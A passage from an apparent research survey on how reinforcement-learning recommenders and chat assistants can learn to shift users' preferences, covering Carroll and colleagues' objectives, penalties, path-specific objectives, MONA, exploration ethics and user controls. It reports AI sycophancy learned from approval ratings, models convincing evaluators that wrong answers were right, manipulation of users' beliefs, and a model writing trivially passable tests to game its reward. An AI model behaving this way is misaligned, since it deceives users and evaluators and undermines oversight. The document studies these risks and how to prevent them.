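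Evidence from real people partly supports this. Williams and colleagues describe a user study from the same period in which Wen and colleagues found that models trained on human approval could learn to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. Later, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o exposed hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users to learned flattery, although nobody has shown that the model targeted vulnerable users.

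*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, reports that predictions of whether users would press thumbs-up or continue a conversation were unsuitable as direct training rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up while saying thanks or good night at the end of a conversation, so the thumbs-up prediction favoured flattery. It also favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because people tended to rate only the final result. The team now uses these predictions among several scores for ranking candidate answers.

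Better models may make targeting easier. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how systems exploit flawed rewards, attributes the greater sycophancy of larger models to their skill at inferring what a user already believes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Shen and colleagues in which chatbots pursuing hidden incentives produced measurable short-term changes in users' beliefs during everyday conversations about advice. This is evidence that such influence works on people, but it doesn't show that a system would learn to exert it from thumbs-up ratings.

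### What deployed systems could have learned

Large platforms have enough users to detect such changes. Piccardi and colleagues detected a two-degree change in feeling with a few hundred people in each group, and Kuaishou's live test had 20 million in its treatment group. A learning system's task is still harder, because it has to work out which of thousands of recommendations caused a change in someone's behaviour.

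The period over which a system counts rewards affects which changes in its users it can learn to cause. YouTube's 2018 system added up rewards over four to ten hours, whereas the shift in opinion on X showed up after seven weeks. A system like YouTube's could be rewarded for getting someone hooked on a series in an afternoon, but not for an interest that takes a month to grow. Selection between versions of a system covers longer periods. Kuaishou's test ran from July to October, which would have been long enough for a version to benefit from slowly changing its viewers.

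Carroll and colleagues point out that the industry became interested in long-term rewards partly to reduce clickbait, which exploits people for a single click, but that a longer horizon makes slower ways of exploiting them possible, and these are harder to detect. In the same paper, they treat clickbait as some evidence that deployed systems already learn to exploit users, since companies have had to demote it deliberately. That evidence is modest, because publishers write misleading headlines whether or not an algorithm has learned to favour them.

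External audits measure what a recommender shows. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used an experiment in which nearly two million accounts kept a chronological feed, and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. On YouTube, auditors also have to separate the recommender's effect from users' own choices, because people who watch extreme videos may have gone looking for them. Auditors can do this by giving automated accounts the same viewing history, then having some follow the recommendations and others copy a real person's choices.

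According to *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), some studies have found that YouTube's algorithm promotes ideological bias, while others suggest that it steers partisan users towards the centre. Gauthier and colleagues read the YouTube research as showing little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with. Their reading counts against the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations routinely lead people to extremes. The research is weaker evidence about user tampering, because an automated account has no opinions to change.

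A direct test would follow Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. A company could train its recommender twice, once on users as they are and once in a simulation where recommendations never change anyone, then look for recommendations that only the first version makes. The simulation would have to be good enough to rule out other differences between the two. Outsiders can't run this test without the company's models and records, and as Carroll and colleagues observe, a company that found manipulation in its own system would have good reason not to disclose it.

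## Judging and limiting influence on users

Every policy influences its users. Even a music app that picked songs at random would introduce some listeners to music they came to like. A designer who wants to prevent user tampering therefore can't forbid all preference shifts, and needs a standard for which ones are acceptable. Choosing that standard is hard because people may see a change as progress afterwards even if they would have seen it as a loss beforehand.

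*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who, for health reasons, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but obeying would make her earlier request pointless. The problem is worse if the assistant caused her to change her mind. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, which would leave her truly satisfied but eating badly.

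### Four standards, three changes

A designer could judge a change in a user's preferences by the user's initial preferences, the preferences they would have developed without the system, their preferences after the change, or their own wishes about how to change. Three examples can help compare these standards. A listener picks up a taste for jazz from a music app. A football fan develops a gambling habit from the betting clips in a feed. A member of an extremist group leaves it after watching videos by former members.

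| Standard | Taste for jazz | Gambling habit | Leaving the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Preferences without the system | Unacceptable, unless the listener would have found jazz anyway | Unacceptable, unless the habit would have formed anyway | Unacceptable, unless the member would have left anyway |
| Preferences after the change | Acceptable | Acceptable while the fan wants to bet | Acceptable |
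| The user's wishes about change | Acceptable if the listener likes to explore | Unacceptable to most people | Depends on whether the member has doubts |

Judging influence by a user's initial preferences protects the football fan, but only because it treats every later preference as a mistake. The judgement also depends on when the records begin. If the fan was already betting heavily when he joined the platform, his initial preferences would favour more betting clips, and helping him to quit would count as unwanted influence.

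Judging influence by what someone would have wanted without the system allows for people to age, learn and change their minds. But it uses the life they would otherwise have led as the standard, and for a member of an extremist group, that may have meant more years among extremists. Nobody can observe that life, and for someone who has used a feed for ten years, "without the system" could mean no feed, a chronological feed or a competitor's feed.

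One good reason to judge influence by the user's preferences after the change is that the person who holds them has to live with the result. But by this standard, joining an extremist group is as acceptable as leaving one, provided the recruit ends up convinced. This standard also gives a system the most reason to manipulate users, because it can improve its evaluation by changing the preferences used to judge it.

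Meta-preferences are people's wishes about how their own preferences should change. Someone may want to develop a taste for jazz but not for gambling, so a designer can use meta-preferences to distinguish the two without relying on anyone else's theory of good taste. This is close to asking which changes the person would endorse on reflection. But many people have never formed such wishes, and earlier influence can shape the wishes they do have. For example, an extremist group may teach its members to distrust everything outsiders show them. A platform that shows a member outsiders' videos anyway may have good reasons, such as protecting the people the group targets, but it can't claim to be following the member's wishes.

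How a change came about may matter as much as the baseline. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's moral judgements over time. A later judgement should count if it reflects better-formed preferences, but an earlier one may deserve priority if the person weighed all the information then and no longer does. By this test, the former extremist's change is probably legitimate and the gambler's probably isn't. However, a platform's click records don't show how carefully anyone thought.

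### Predicting a shift before it happens

Whatever the standard, a designer has to know what a policy would do to people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate this from records that platforms already have:

1. Collect records of what earlier policies offered each person and what the person chose.
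2. Assume a rule that links choices to preferences. In their rule, people are more likely to choose an item the better it matches what they currently like.
3. Train a neural network to estimate a person's next preferences from their history, so that these preferences and the rule together predict the next choice.
4. Simulate the new policy. It offers a list of items, the simulated person chooses one, the choice joins the history, and the network updates its estimate of the person's preferences. Repeat this for as many steps as needed.
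5. Measure how much of the resulting engagement depends on preferences that the policy itself induced.

The second step needs this rule because nobody can observe preferences directly. A wrong rule could produce wrong estimates of preferences, but in the researchers' tests a somewhat mistaken rule did little harm. Worse rules also predicted choices less accurately, so engineers could treat poor predictions as a sign that the rule was wrong.

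The last step uses this formula:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the person chooses at step t under the new policy, uₜ is their preferences by then, and sₜ is a set of "safe" preferences for comparison. The dot is a product measuring how well an item matches a set of preferences, and the researchers use this match as the value of engaging with the item. E is the average over possible histories. Both terms use the same item, so the distance D is the engagement that would disappear if the person still had the safe preferences.

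Carroll and colleagues use two versions of the safe preferences: the person's initial preferences, and how those preferences would have changed under random recommendations, which the researchers call natural shifts. They would rather compare against someone who could survey the whole catalogue and choose freely, but such data cannot exist, so they use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. Earlier policies have already shaped existing users' preferences, so the researchers propose a second model that estimates these users' initial preferences from their later behaviour.

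### Results on simulated users

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they could check the estimates against true preferences only in simulation. They placed tastes on a circle and started all users in roughly the same spot. The users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the available content to satisfy. The researchers made users' choices more predictable in two regions of the circle, which allowed a recommender to earn more from anyone it moved there. A long-horizon policy, trained by reinforcement learning, drove users into one small region. A short-horizon policy moved them the same way, but less strongly. Users drifted in the opposite direction when recommendations were random.

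The researchers then scored each policy's recommendations three times, using the users' current preferences, their initial preferences and their natural ones. The averages over 1,000 simulated histories were:

| Policy | Current | Initial | Natural | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

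On the summed measure, the long-horizon policy scored 35% lower than the short-horizon policy, which scored 40% lower than the penalised one. The long-horizon policy had the highest current engagement, but users would have got nothing from the same items if they had kept their initial tastes. Its distance from initial preferences was 7.57, about twice the short-horizon policy's 3.72.

The penalised policy's high score shows that training can reduce such shifts, but not that users would be better off, because the researchers trained the policy to maximise the same sum they used to judge it. The policy also scored 30% lower on current engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon policy. The paper describes this loss as slight, but Kuaishou's engineers count gains of 0.1% as successes. The penalised policy's distance from initial preferences was slightly negative, which means that its choices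 suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones.

A real platform would have to train and judge its policy with the learned model of users. When Carroll and colleagues trained policies this way, the penalised one still scored far higher (15.52 against 3.36). The learned model ranked the two policies correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised policy's score at 7.17, more than double the true figure. A company that released any policy scoring above a fixed threshold could therefore approve the unpenalised one by mistake.

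The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

### What the penalty does to song B

In the two-song example, song A leaves the listener's taste alone, while song B raises the chance of a second play to 0.9. Suppose that song B is jazz, that more jazz follows it, and that under their initial taste the listener would have played this second song with probability 0.3. The first song adds nothing to the distance, because the listener's taste hasn't changed yet. The second adds 0.9 − 0.3, so the distance for song B is 0.6, and for song A it is zero. If the designer subtracts the distance multiplied by a weight w, the totals are:

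Song A: 1.14

Song B: 1.31 − 0.6w

The system switches to song A once 0.6w exceeds 0.17, that is, when w is above about 0.28. Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight in their experiment, which is equivalent to subtracting one third of the distance from each baseline. A penalty of that strength would rule out song B.

The penalty would block song B even if the listener later called it the best song the app had ever played them, because the distance measures only how far their taste moved.

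The penalty can also let a harmful shift through. Suppose that the football fan clicks on betting clips with probability 0.7 at first and 0.9 once he has the habit, and on match highlights with probability 0.6 throughout. Betting clips score higher from the start. Once the habit has formed, each one scores 0.9 − 0.2w, which still beats 0.6 unless w is at least 1.5. Any weight between 0.28 and 1.5 would therefore keep jazz from the listener while leaving betting clips in the fan's feed. The penalty is largest for people who begin with little interest in something, because their preferences have further to move than those of a fan who is already half hooked.

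This is a stronger objection to using the distance as an automatic penalty than to using it as an alarm, which Carroll and colleagues also suggest. If a policy moves people much further than the baselines do, a company can look at who is changing and how before deciding whether to release the policy.

### Eight objectives and their flaws

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues asks a more basic question, which is whose preferences a system should satisfy when they change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed function assigns the rewards. In their model, the reward also depends on the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which covers everything that affects how they evaluate things. An action can change θ as well as the rest of the world. The designer then has to say which θ judges each action. Three simple possibilities are:

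Real-time: add up R(sₜ, aₜ), as judged by θₜ

Initial: add up R(sₜ, aₜ), as judged by θ₀

Final: add up R(sₜ, aₜ), as judged by the last θ

Their main example concerns a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to believe them if he did. The first one he sees gets a reward of −100, because he judges it before it changes him. Each later one gets +100. With these real-time judgements, the total reward is −100 after the first, 0 after the second and +100 after the third, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. If his final preferences are used instead, even a single conspiracy theory gets a positive reward, because he already believes it when he evaluates it.

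Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these three:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each moment | Pays the system to change users when later gains exceed the early cost |
| Final | The user's at the end | Pays for any change that makes the user approve |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Locks preferences in, and may leave the user miserable |
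| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Rules out improving on that course, yet can still encourage unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, with their natural course left undisturbed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The user's now, looking one step ahead | Still permits clickbait, and weakens the system |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the user |
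| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the user could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

A system that serves a user's initial preferences can still have a reason to change the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a young man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life would make him unhappy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences urges him to become one. He does and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his younger self would have wanted it to.

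Unambiguous desirability is the researchers' own proposal. It permits a policy only if every version of the user, before or after any possible change, would consider it at least as good as inaction. Among the permitted policies, the system must pick one that cannot be replaced with a better one for some versions of the user without making things worse for others. This guarantees that no version of the user loses, but Bob's two versions disagree about every conspiracy theory, so the system could only do nothing. It would also leave the extremist in the group if their present self objects to leaving.

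The result depends on what counts as inaction. If it means that the music app plays nothing, song B passes easily, because the listener would play it sometimes even with their initial taste. But song B fails if inaction means continuing with the listener's usual songs.

Each of these objectives resembles a method already in use. Reinforcement learning recommenders come closest to the real-time objective, since they count each click as it happens. The standard way of training chat assistants resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Modelling one user's preferences and then training a system to satisfy them resembles the initial objective. A therapy chatbot trained that way might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would later question.

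The rewards alone don't determine which objective is right. Suppose Bob's feed offers workouts instead of conspiracy theories, and he hates the first workout but enjoys every later one. The rewards are still −100 and +100, but most people would now want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a designer must either accept a system that does little or take a position on which influence is legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

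### Limits on how people change

Carroll and colleagues left explicit meta-preferences out of their model and acknowledged this as a limitation. Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat them as constraints in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper written in response. The system maximises its best estimate of the user's well-being, but it may not set the user's impulses against their deeper commitments or make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate. When it is unsure what the user wants, it should keep their options open. At the end of the period, the user must also broadly endorse how things went. Taken alone, this last requirement has the same flaw as the final objective, because a successfully manipulated user would also endorse the outcome.

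An influence budget is meant to guard against this. Let Δₜ be the distance at step t between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under a baseline policy. The limits are:

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … ≤ B

Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

B limits the total influence, and δ is supposed to limit its speed. The baseline can vary with the setting. For example, a tutoring program could be compared with a human tutor instead of with no teaching.

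As written, the first limit uses up some of the budget at every step that a change lasts. If the listener's taste for jazz counts as a distance of 0.6, a budget of 6 runs out after ten steps, even though nothing has changed since the first. A more extreme but brief change could fit within the same budget. The second limit restricts how far someone is from the baseline, not how fast they got there, so a person could jump to the limit overnight, while someone who changed gradually over years would be stopped at the same point. To limit speed, it would have to restrict the growth of Δₜ from one step to the next.

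Designers could fix both problems, and Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch, without experiments. They also concede a more basic difficulty. Comparison with no intervention helps to limit manipulation, but it isn't enough when a person's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They argue that intervening may preserve the person's agency in such cases. This would allow a platform to help the extremist leave, but someone would have to decide which courses are harmful, and the baseline was supposed to avoid that normative choice.

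Users can also try to limit the drift in their own opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who click less when their opinions have moved too far from where they began. Each time the gap reaches a set tolerance, the user divides their probability of clicking by a fixed number. In the model this reduces drift, and it leaves users better off than clicking at a steady rate if they care enough about keeping their opinions. But if the recommendations and their friends' opinions stay far from their own, their clicking falls towards zero, and they miss content they would have been glad to discover.

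The strategy also requires people to notice that they are changing. In the reranking experiment on X, about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. The model also assumes that something keeps pulling people back towards their original opinions, but people who tried X's algorithmic feed kept following the accounts it had led them to.

### Giving no credit for changing the user

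A designer can remove a system's incentive to influence users instead of penalising the influence. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training a system without credit for any reward it gains by changing the user's preferences. They call preferences a "delicate" part of the environment because it is hard to specify which ones are desirable, and deliberately changing them can easily do damage.

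To score an action, the system simulates its consequences but replaces the user's future preferences with those they would have had after a default action. The designer can base the default on a trusted policy, a rule about how preferences usually develop, or the user's present preferences.

With present preferences as the default, song B scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.77 if more jazz follows it. If the app goes back to song A for the second play, song B scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.04. Song A scores 1.14, so the system chooses it in either case. Apart from the discounting, this has the same effect as a penalty weight of 1 measured from the listener's initial taste, so it also blocks the welcome discovery.

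A path-specific objective doesn't require preferences to stay fixed, however. If the listener comes home from a holiday in love with jazz, the app will play jazz. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the difference between causing a change and responding to one with a simulated robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the water and collects a reward of 10. The path-specific learner takes the long way round for a reward of 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path, because it gains nothing by acting as if the path were still blocked.

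The approach would also rule out the polarising strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where the system shows left-wing users right-wing articles that few of them click on. Without credit for the resulting change in users, the system would only lose clicks by showing those articles.

Training such a system is difficult. Except for effects one step ahead, no experiment can measure how much reward comes through users' preferences and how much comes by other routes. Engineers would need to simulate how preferences develop, and the simulation would have all the uncertainties of the learned user model. They would also have to decide what to protect. In their own test, Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate. They let the system increase readers' loyalty to the service, reasoning that good service earns loyalty, but loyalty may be what most needs protecting in someone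 who scrolls at midnight.

### Harm without an incentive

A system that has no incentive to change people can still change them for the worse. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raised this objection to an earlier proposal of the same type, using that proposal's diagram of a recommender that influences opinions to get clicks. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting. A system that kept choosing the most interesting content would radicalise this user without planning to.

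The football fan is in the same position. He clicks on betting clips with probability 0.7 and on highlights with probability 0.6, so a path-specific system shows him betting clips even though it isn't rewarded for creating a betting habit. Once the habit has formed, the system treats his new preferences as given and shows him more betting clips.

Armstrong and Gorman and the researchers they criticised agreed that a system may influence something as a side effect even when it has no incentive to control it. The 2022 paper also accepts this, and its method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand pressure from many directions. The experiments on X give some reason for doubt, since seven weeks of the algorithmic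 feed changed some users' opinions, whatever the algorithm's incentives were.

Their own simulation shows how much difference an incentive makes when stability fails. They reused the simulated news service in which readers become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in readers' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing readers the same topics they already liked.

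Removing a system's incentive to change its users protects them against strategies that work only by changing them, such as polarising them first, but the system may still repeatedly show them what they already find hard to resist. For known dangers such as gambling, directly restricting what the system may show works better.

### Shorter horizons

A cruder way to withhold credit is to lower the discount factor or shorten the period over which the system adds up rewards, until it chooses song A as a bandit would. Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish three effects of a shorter horizon. The system can't learn a strategy that takes longer to carry out than the period it is trained on. A strategy that it could carry out may no longer earn enough reward to be chosen, as when Bob's feed is optimised only one step ahead. The system also stops taking later harms into account.

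The first two effects make short horizons attractive as a safeguard. The researchers prove that, in simple cases where a user's preferences can change once, irreversibly, a real-time objective will always favour the change over a long enough horizon if the user brings more reward on average afterwards. Song B fits this pattern if the new taste is permanent.

The third effect is that a misleading headline gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a designer who shortens the horizon to prevent slow manipulation can end up with more clickbait. In the 2022 simulation, the short-horizon policy also pushed people towards the same region as the long-horizon policy, but less strongly. The experiments with copied recommenders showed that selecting between versions of a system can bring the incentive back.

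It isn't clear how much performance a platform would lose by using a shorter planning horizon. In tests on stored records by Matveev and colleagues, a model trained only to predict tracks that people would respond to well beat a plain next-track predictor, but by less than the reinforcement learner did, so looking ahead within a session had some benefit. The evidence from YouTube's 2018 experiments is weaker than it seems because, as Rawat points out, they never isolated the benefit of accounting for how recommendations change users over time. The measured gains came from showing a wider range of videos and from correcting for whole pages of recommendations, and a company might keep many of those gains with a shorter horizon.

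In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep foresight without the incentive. They train a system to look only one step ahead, but its immediate reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing the outcome. The system can then follow long-term plans, but only ones whose steps the overseer understands and approves of.

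In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. With the new method, it received a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs. When the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, systems could again learn to exploit their rewards over several steps.

The music app would choose song B if the overseer rated its future value more than 0.1 above song A's, enough to offset song B's lower chance of being played now. An overseer could give jazz that rating but withhold it from a genre that people play compulsively and regret. Unlike a penalty on distance, this approach can allow a welcome discovery while blocking a harmful shift, if the overseer can tell the two apart in advance.

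Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems, because it may also prevent a system from finding good strategies that no overseer would have thought of, and they considered the present risks too limited to justify that drawback. The method also doesn't prevent flattery, since a flattering answer earns approval in a single step. If the app asked listeners to approve each new direction, it would gain nothing from gradually changing them, but it would still gain from making song B sound better than it is.

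## Consent and control for users

One safeguard against unwanted influence is to ask users for consent and let them change their minds later. This works only if users understand what they are agreeing to and the controls affect what the system does. Reinforcement learning makes both conditions harder to meet, because nobody can fully describe in advance what a system will learn, and because the system sometimes explores by deliberately choosing something other than its best guess.

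### Exploration as an experiment

A system that explores is experimenting on people, since it uses one person's reaction to choose for everyone. Bird, Barocas and colleagues call this autonomous experimentation in *Exploring or Exploiting?* and argue that its particular risks have had too little attention, even though experiments on Facebook's users caused controversy. An exploring recommender doesn't need the question, sample or end date that a human experimenter normally picks.

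Suppose a platform picks 1% of its recommendations at random and each of its 100 million users sees 200 recommendations a day. Users get an average of two random items a day, but on any given day about 101,000 of them get eight or more. Over a year, nearly a third of users will have at least one such day.

The harm from random recommendations depends on which items the system can pick as well as how often it picks at random. Eight odd songs out of 200 are a small nuisance, but one extreme diet video may be too many for someone recovering from an eating disorder. Greene and colleagues treat this as a question of fairness, since the risk falls on some users by chance while everyone else benefits from what the system learns.

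If the platform in this example limited each person to four random items a day, it would lose less than 4% of its exploratory data, and with a limit of five it would lose about 1%. It could avoid that loss by giving everyone exactly two random items a day, at random times. If it uses a cap, it must record that the chance of a random item fell to zero once someone reached the limit. Otherwise, later estimates that weight each choice by its probability will be wrong.

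Restricting exploration to safe options, as YouTube did in 2018, has a bigger drawback, because the system learns nothing about the items it leaves out. A music app that tried only songs with at least a 0.55 chance of a play would never try song B, whose chance is 0.5, or learn that it makes later plays more likely. Designers could instead define safety by content and let the system explore freely within a vetted catalogue, but someone would have to vet it.

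Relying on volunteers probably has the greatest drawbacks of these options. The platform in the example collects 200 million reactions to random items a day. If 5% of users volunteered, each would have to see 40 random items a day to supply as many, which is a fifth of everything they were shown. If they saw only two a day, the platform would have a twentieth of the data and its estimates would be about 4.5 times as uncertain. Volunteers are also likely to be more curious than other users, so a system trained on their reactions might overestimate how much everyone else enjoys surprises.

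### The emotional contagion study

The best-known dispute about consent to platform experiments concerns a Facebook study, which didn't use reinforcement learning. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people. It hid some of their friends' posts containing positive words from one group, and some containing negative words from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words.

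A 2014 study changed the emotional content of Facebook users' news feeds to test whether this affected the emotions they expressed in their own posts. The effect was tiny, and the outcry was mostly about consent. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. The journal that published the study later expressed concern that it might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

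The ethical principles for research on people come from medical research. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* describes how the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and how the Belmont Report of 1979 followed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service studied men with syphilis for four decades. The Nuremberg Code requires voluntary consent. Under the Belmont Report, researchers should respect people's autonomy, weigh benefits against harms and share the burdens of research fairly. Greene and colleagues add that clinicians and academics who try to modify behaviour need transparency and consent, and in the United States usually a review board's approval. A platform can use similar techniques without independent approval. Accepting its terms of service is a poor substitute for consent, because a user can't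 decline the experiments and keep the account.

Defenders of platform testing reply that companies also impose untested changes on users. A trial exposes only some users to a change that an ordinary launch would impose on all of them, and it at least shows whether the change does harm. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the habit of objecting only to the trial.

The reply is persuasive when a company would be willing to give either version to everyone. It is less persuasive for the Facebook study, since the company wasn't about to launch a feed with friends' good news removed. It also fits exploration badly, because the system then shows a person an item that its own estimates rate as worse for them. And if untested launches can do as much harm as trials, that is a reason to scrutinise launches too.

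American research rules allow a review board to waive individual consent if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. Platforms could similarly let an independent board approve routine comparisons between acceptable versions without individual consent, while experiments meant to alter moods or beliefs would need each participant's agreement. Such agreement is feasible, since Piccardi and colleagues reranked the X feeds of people who had all signed up for a study.

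### Agreeing to something nobody has learned yet

Informed consent normally depends on a description of what will happen. The operator of a system that explores can't fully describe what it will try, and the policy that emerges from training is even harder to describe in advance. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, users might have agreed to a system that "learns which political articles you like", but they would not have understood that they were agreeing to a series of opposing articles that hardened their views, which no designer had planned either.

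People consent to things whose details nobody knows yet. A patient lets a surgeon make decisions during an operation, and a pupil lets a music teacher choose the pieces. The patient can consent because they know what the surgeon is trying to achieve, what is off limits and who will investigate if something goes wrong. A platform could disclose the equivalent facts before training begins: what the reward is, how far ahead the system adds it up, what it may try, how often it may experiment on one person, and how to leave. Users can consent to a process with those bounds, though not to its result. The consent should lapse if the company changes the bounds or discovers that the policy has learned something users would want to know about.

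Asking users for consent again later is a limited safeguard, because the system's recommendations may have changed their answer. For example, a football fan may answer differently after a year of being shown betting clips. A company could show people how their viewing has changed since they first agreed, which would at least give them something to compare. It can't treat continued use as renewed consent, because that may only be habit.

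### Kinds of control

Controls let people act on their preferences after they have joined. They differ in which part of the system they change:

| Control | What the user does | Evidence that it changes what people see |
|---|---|---|
| Switching personalisation off | Chooses a feed ordered by time | Strong, from experiments on several platforms |
| Resetting | Deletes some or all of the history the system uses | Partial, from removing single videos on YouTube |
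| Correcting inferences | Rejects an item, a source or a supposed interest | Mixed, from YouTube |
| Choosing among rankings | Picks a different rule for ordering posts | Strong in research settings |
| Stating goals in words | Types what they want more or less of | Mainly companies' own descriptions |
| Helping to set the reward | Defines what counts as success | Small studies of the reward alone |

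The strong evidence on user control comes from experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X, and from feeds that people built around their own values. Switching personalisation off doesn't undo its earlier influence, because a chronological feed still includes accounts that the algorithm led someone to follow.

### YouTube's buttons in 2022

The largest independent test of user controls, Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), is now mostly of historical interest. In it, 22,722 volunteers shared data about their YouTube recommendations through a browser extension, and 2,757 people answered a survey. The extension added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none in a control group, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

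Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, an illustrated summary of the results, gives the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented:

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even the best of these controls let more than half of the unwanted videos through. The effects could also wear off. One participant used the controls to remove medical videos, but they returned in large numbers a month later, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to*. In the survey, 39.3% of participants said the controls had changed nothing, 23% reported mixed results and 27.6% said the unwanted recommendations had stopped.

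YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood its systems. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, the company said its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That is a fair defence of the channel button, whose label promises only to block a channel, but a weak defence of "Not interested", which most people would take to cover more than a single video. The volunteers had also chosen to install a tool for reporting regrettable recommendations, so they may have been harder to please than most users, though this matters more for the survey than for the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

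### Controls launched in 2025 and 2026

Platforms have since moved from buttons to controls that let people describe their interests in words. In December 2025, Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for its Reels video feed in the United States. *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (Arab News, 2025) reports that the feature lists the main interests the system has inferred for a person and lets the person type in others. Instagram extended it to the main feed in June 2026, but people can't use it to get more posts from accounts they follow, according to *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026).

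Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026), a reprinted TechCrunch overview, describes similar tools elsewhere. In February 2026, Threads began letting people adjust their feeds by publishing a post addressed to "Dear Algo". It added a private version in June, with requests that last one, three or seven days. TikTok has sliders for topics such as sport and dance, and since 2025 its keyword filters have also caught synonyms, so blocking "remodeling" blocks "renovation". *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt for adding or removing interests.

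These tools are easier to understand than a "Not interested" button, and the list of inferred interests shows people information that platforms used to hide. But launch announcements only describe what a tool is meant to do. Showing that it works would require a randomised test like Mozilla's, with a control group whose requests had no effect.

Most of the new controls also do not change the reward. If someone tells an app that they like baseball, the app can use that information to keep them watching for longer. Meta's *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025) says that each video a person saves helps to tailor their recommendations, and that this has increased watch time. More watch time may mean that people found better videos, but the potato-chip model showed why it may not. Such a control serves users to the extent that what they want matches what the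 platform rewards.

Controls that work against the reward are rarer and often weaker. Meta's *User Control*, a list of the company's tools updated in March 2026, includes a chronological feed, a 30-day pause on suggested posts, a sleep mode that stops notifications at night, and a "Daily Time Limit" that is only a reminder.

### Rewards that users define

A more ambitious idea is to let each person define what the system should count as success. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, tested a way of doing this through conversation. Their 21 participants watched a simulated character move around a grid of four orchards, picking apples and sometimes collecting rubbish, and had to teach the system what "respectful" behaviour meant to them. It worked as follows:

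1. The participant watched a few very different examples and explained whether the character had behaved respectfully in each.
2. A language model guessed which features the participant cared about and suggested others to consider.
3. The participant confirmed or revised these and could judge the examples again.
4. The system asked about the example it was least sure of.
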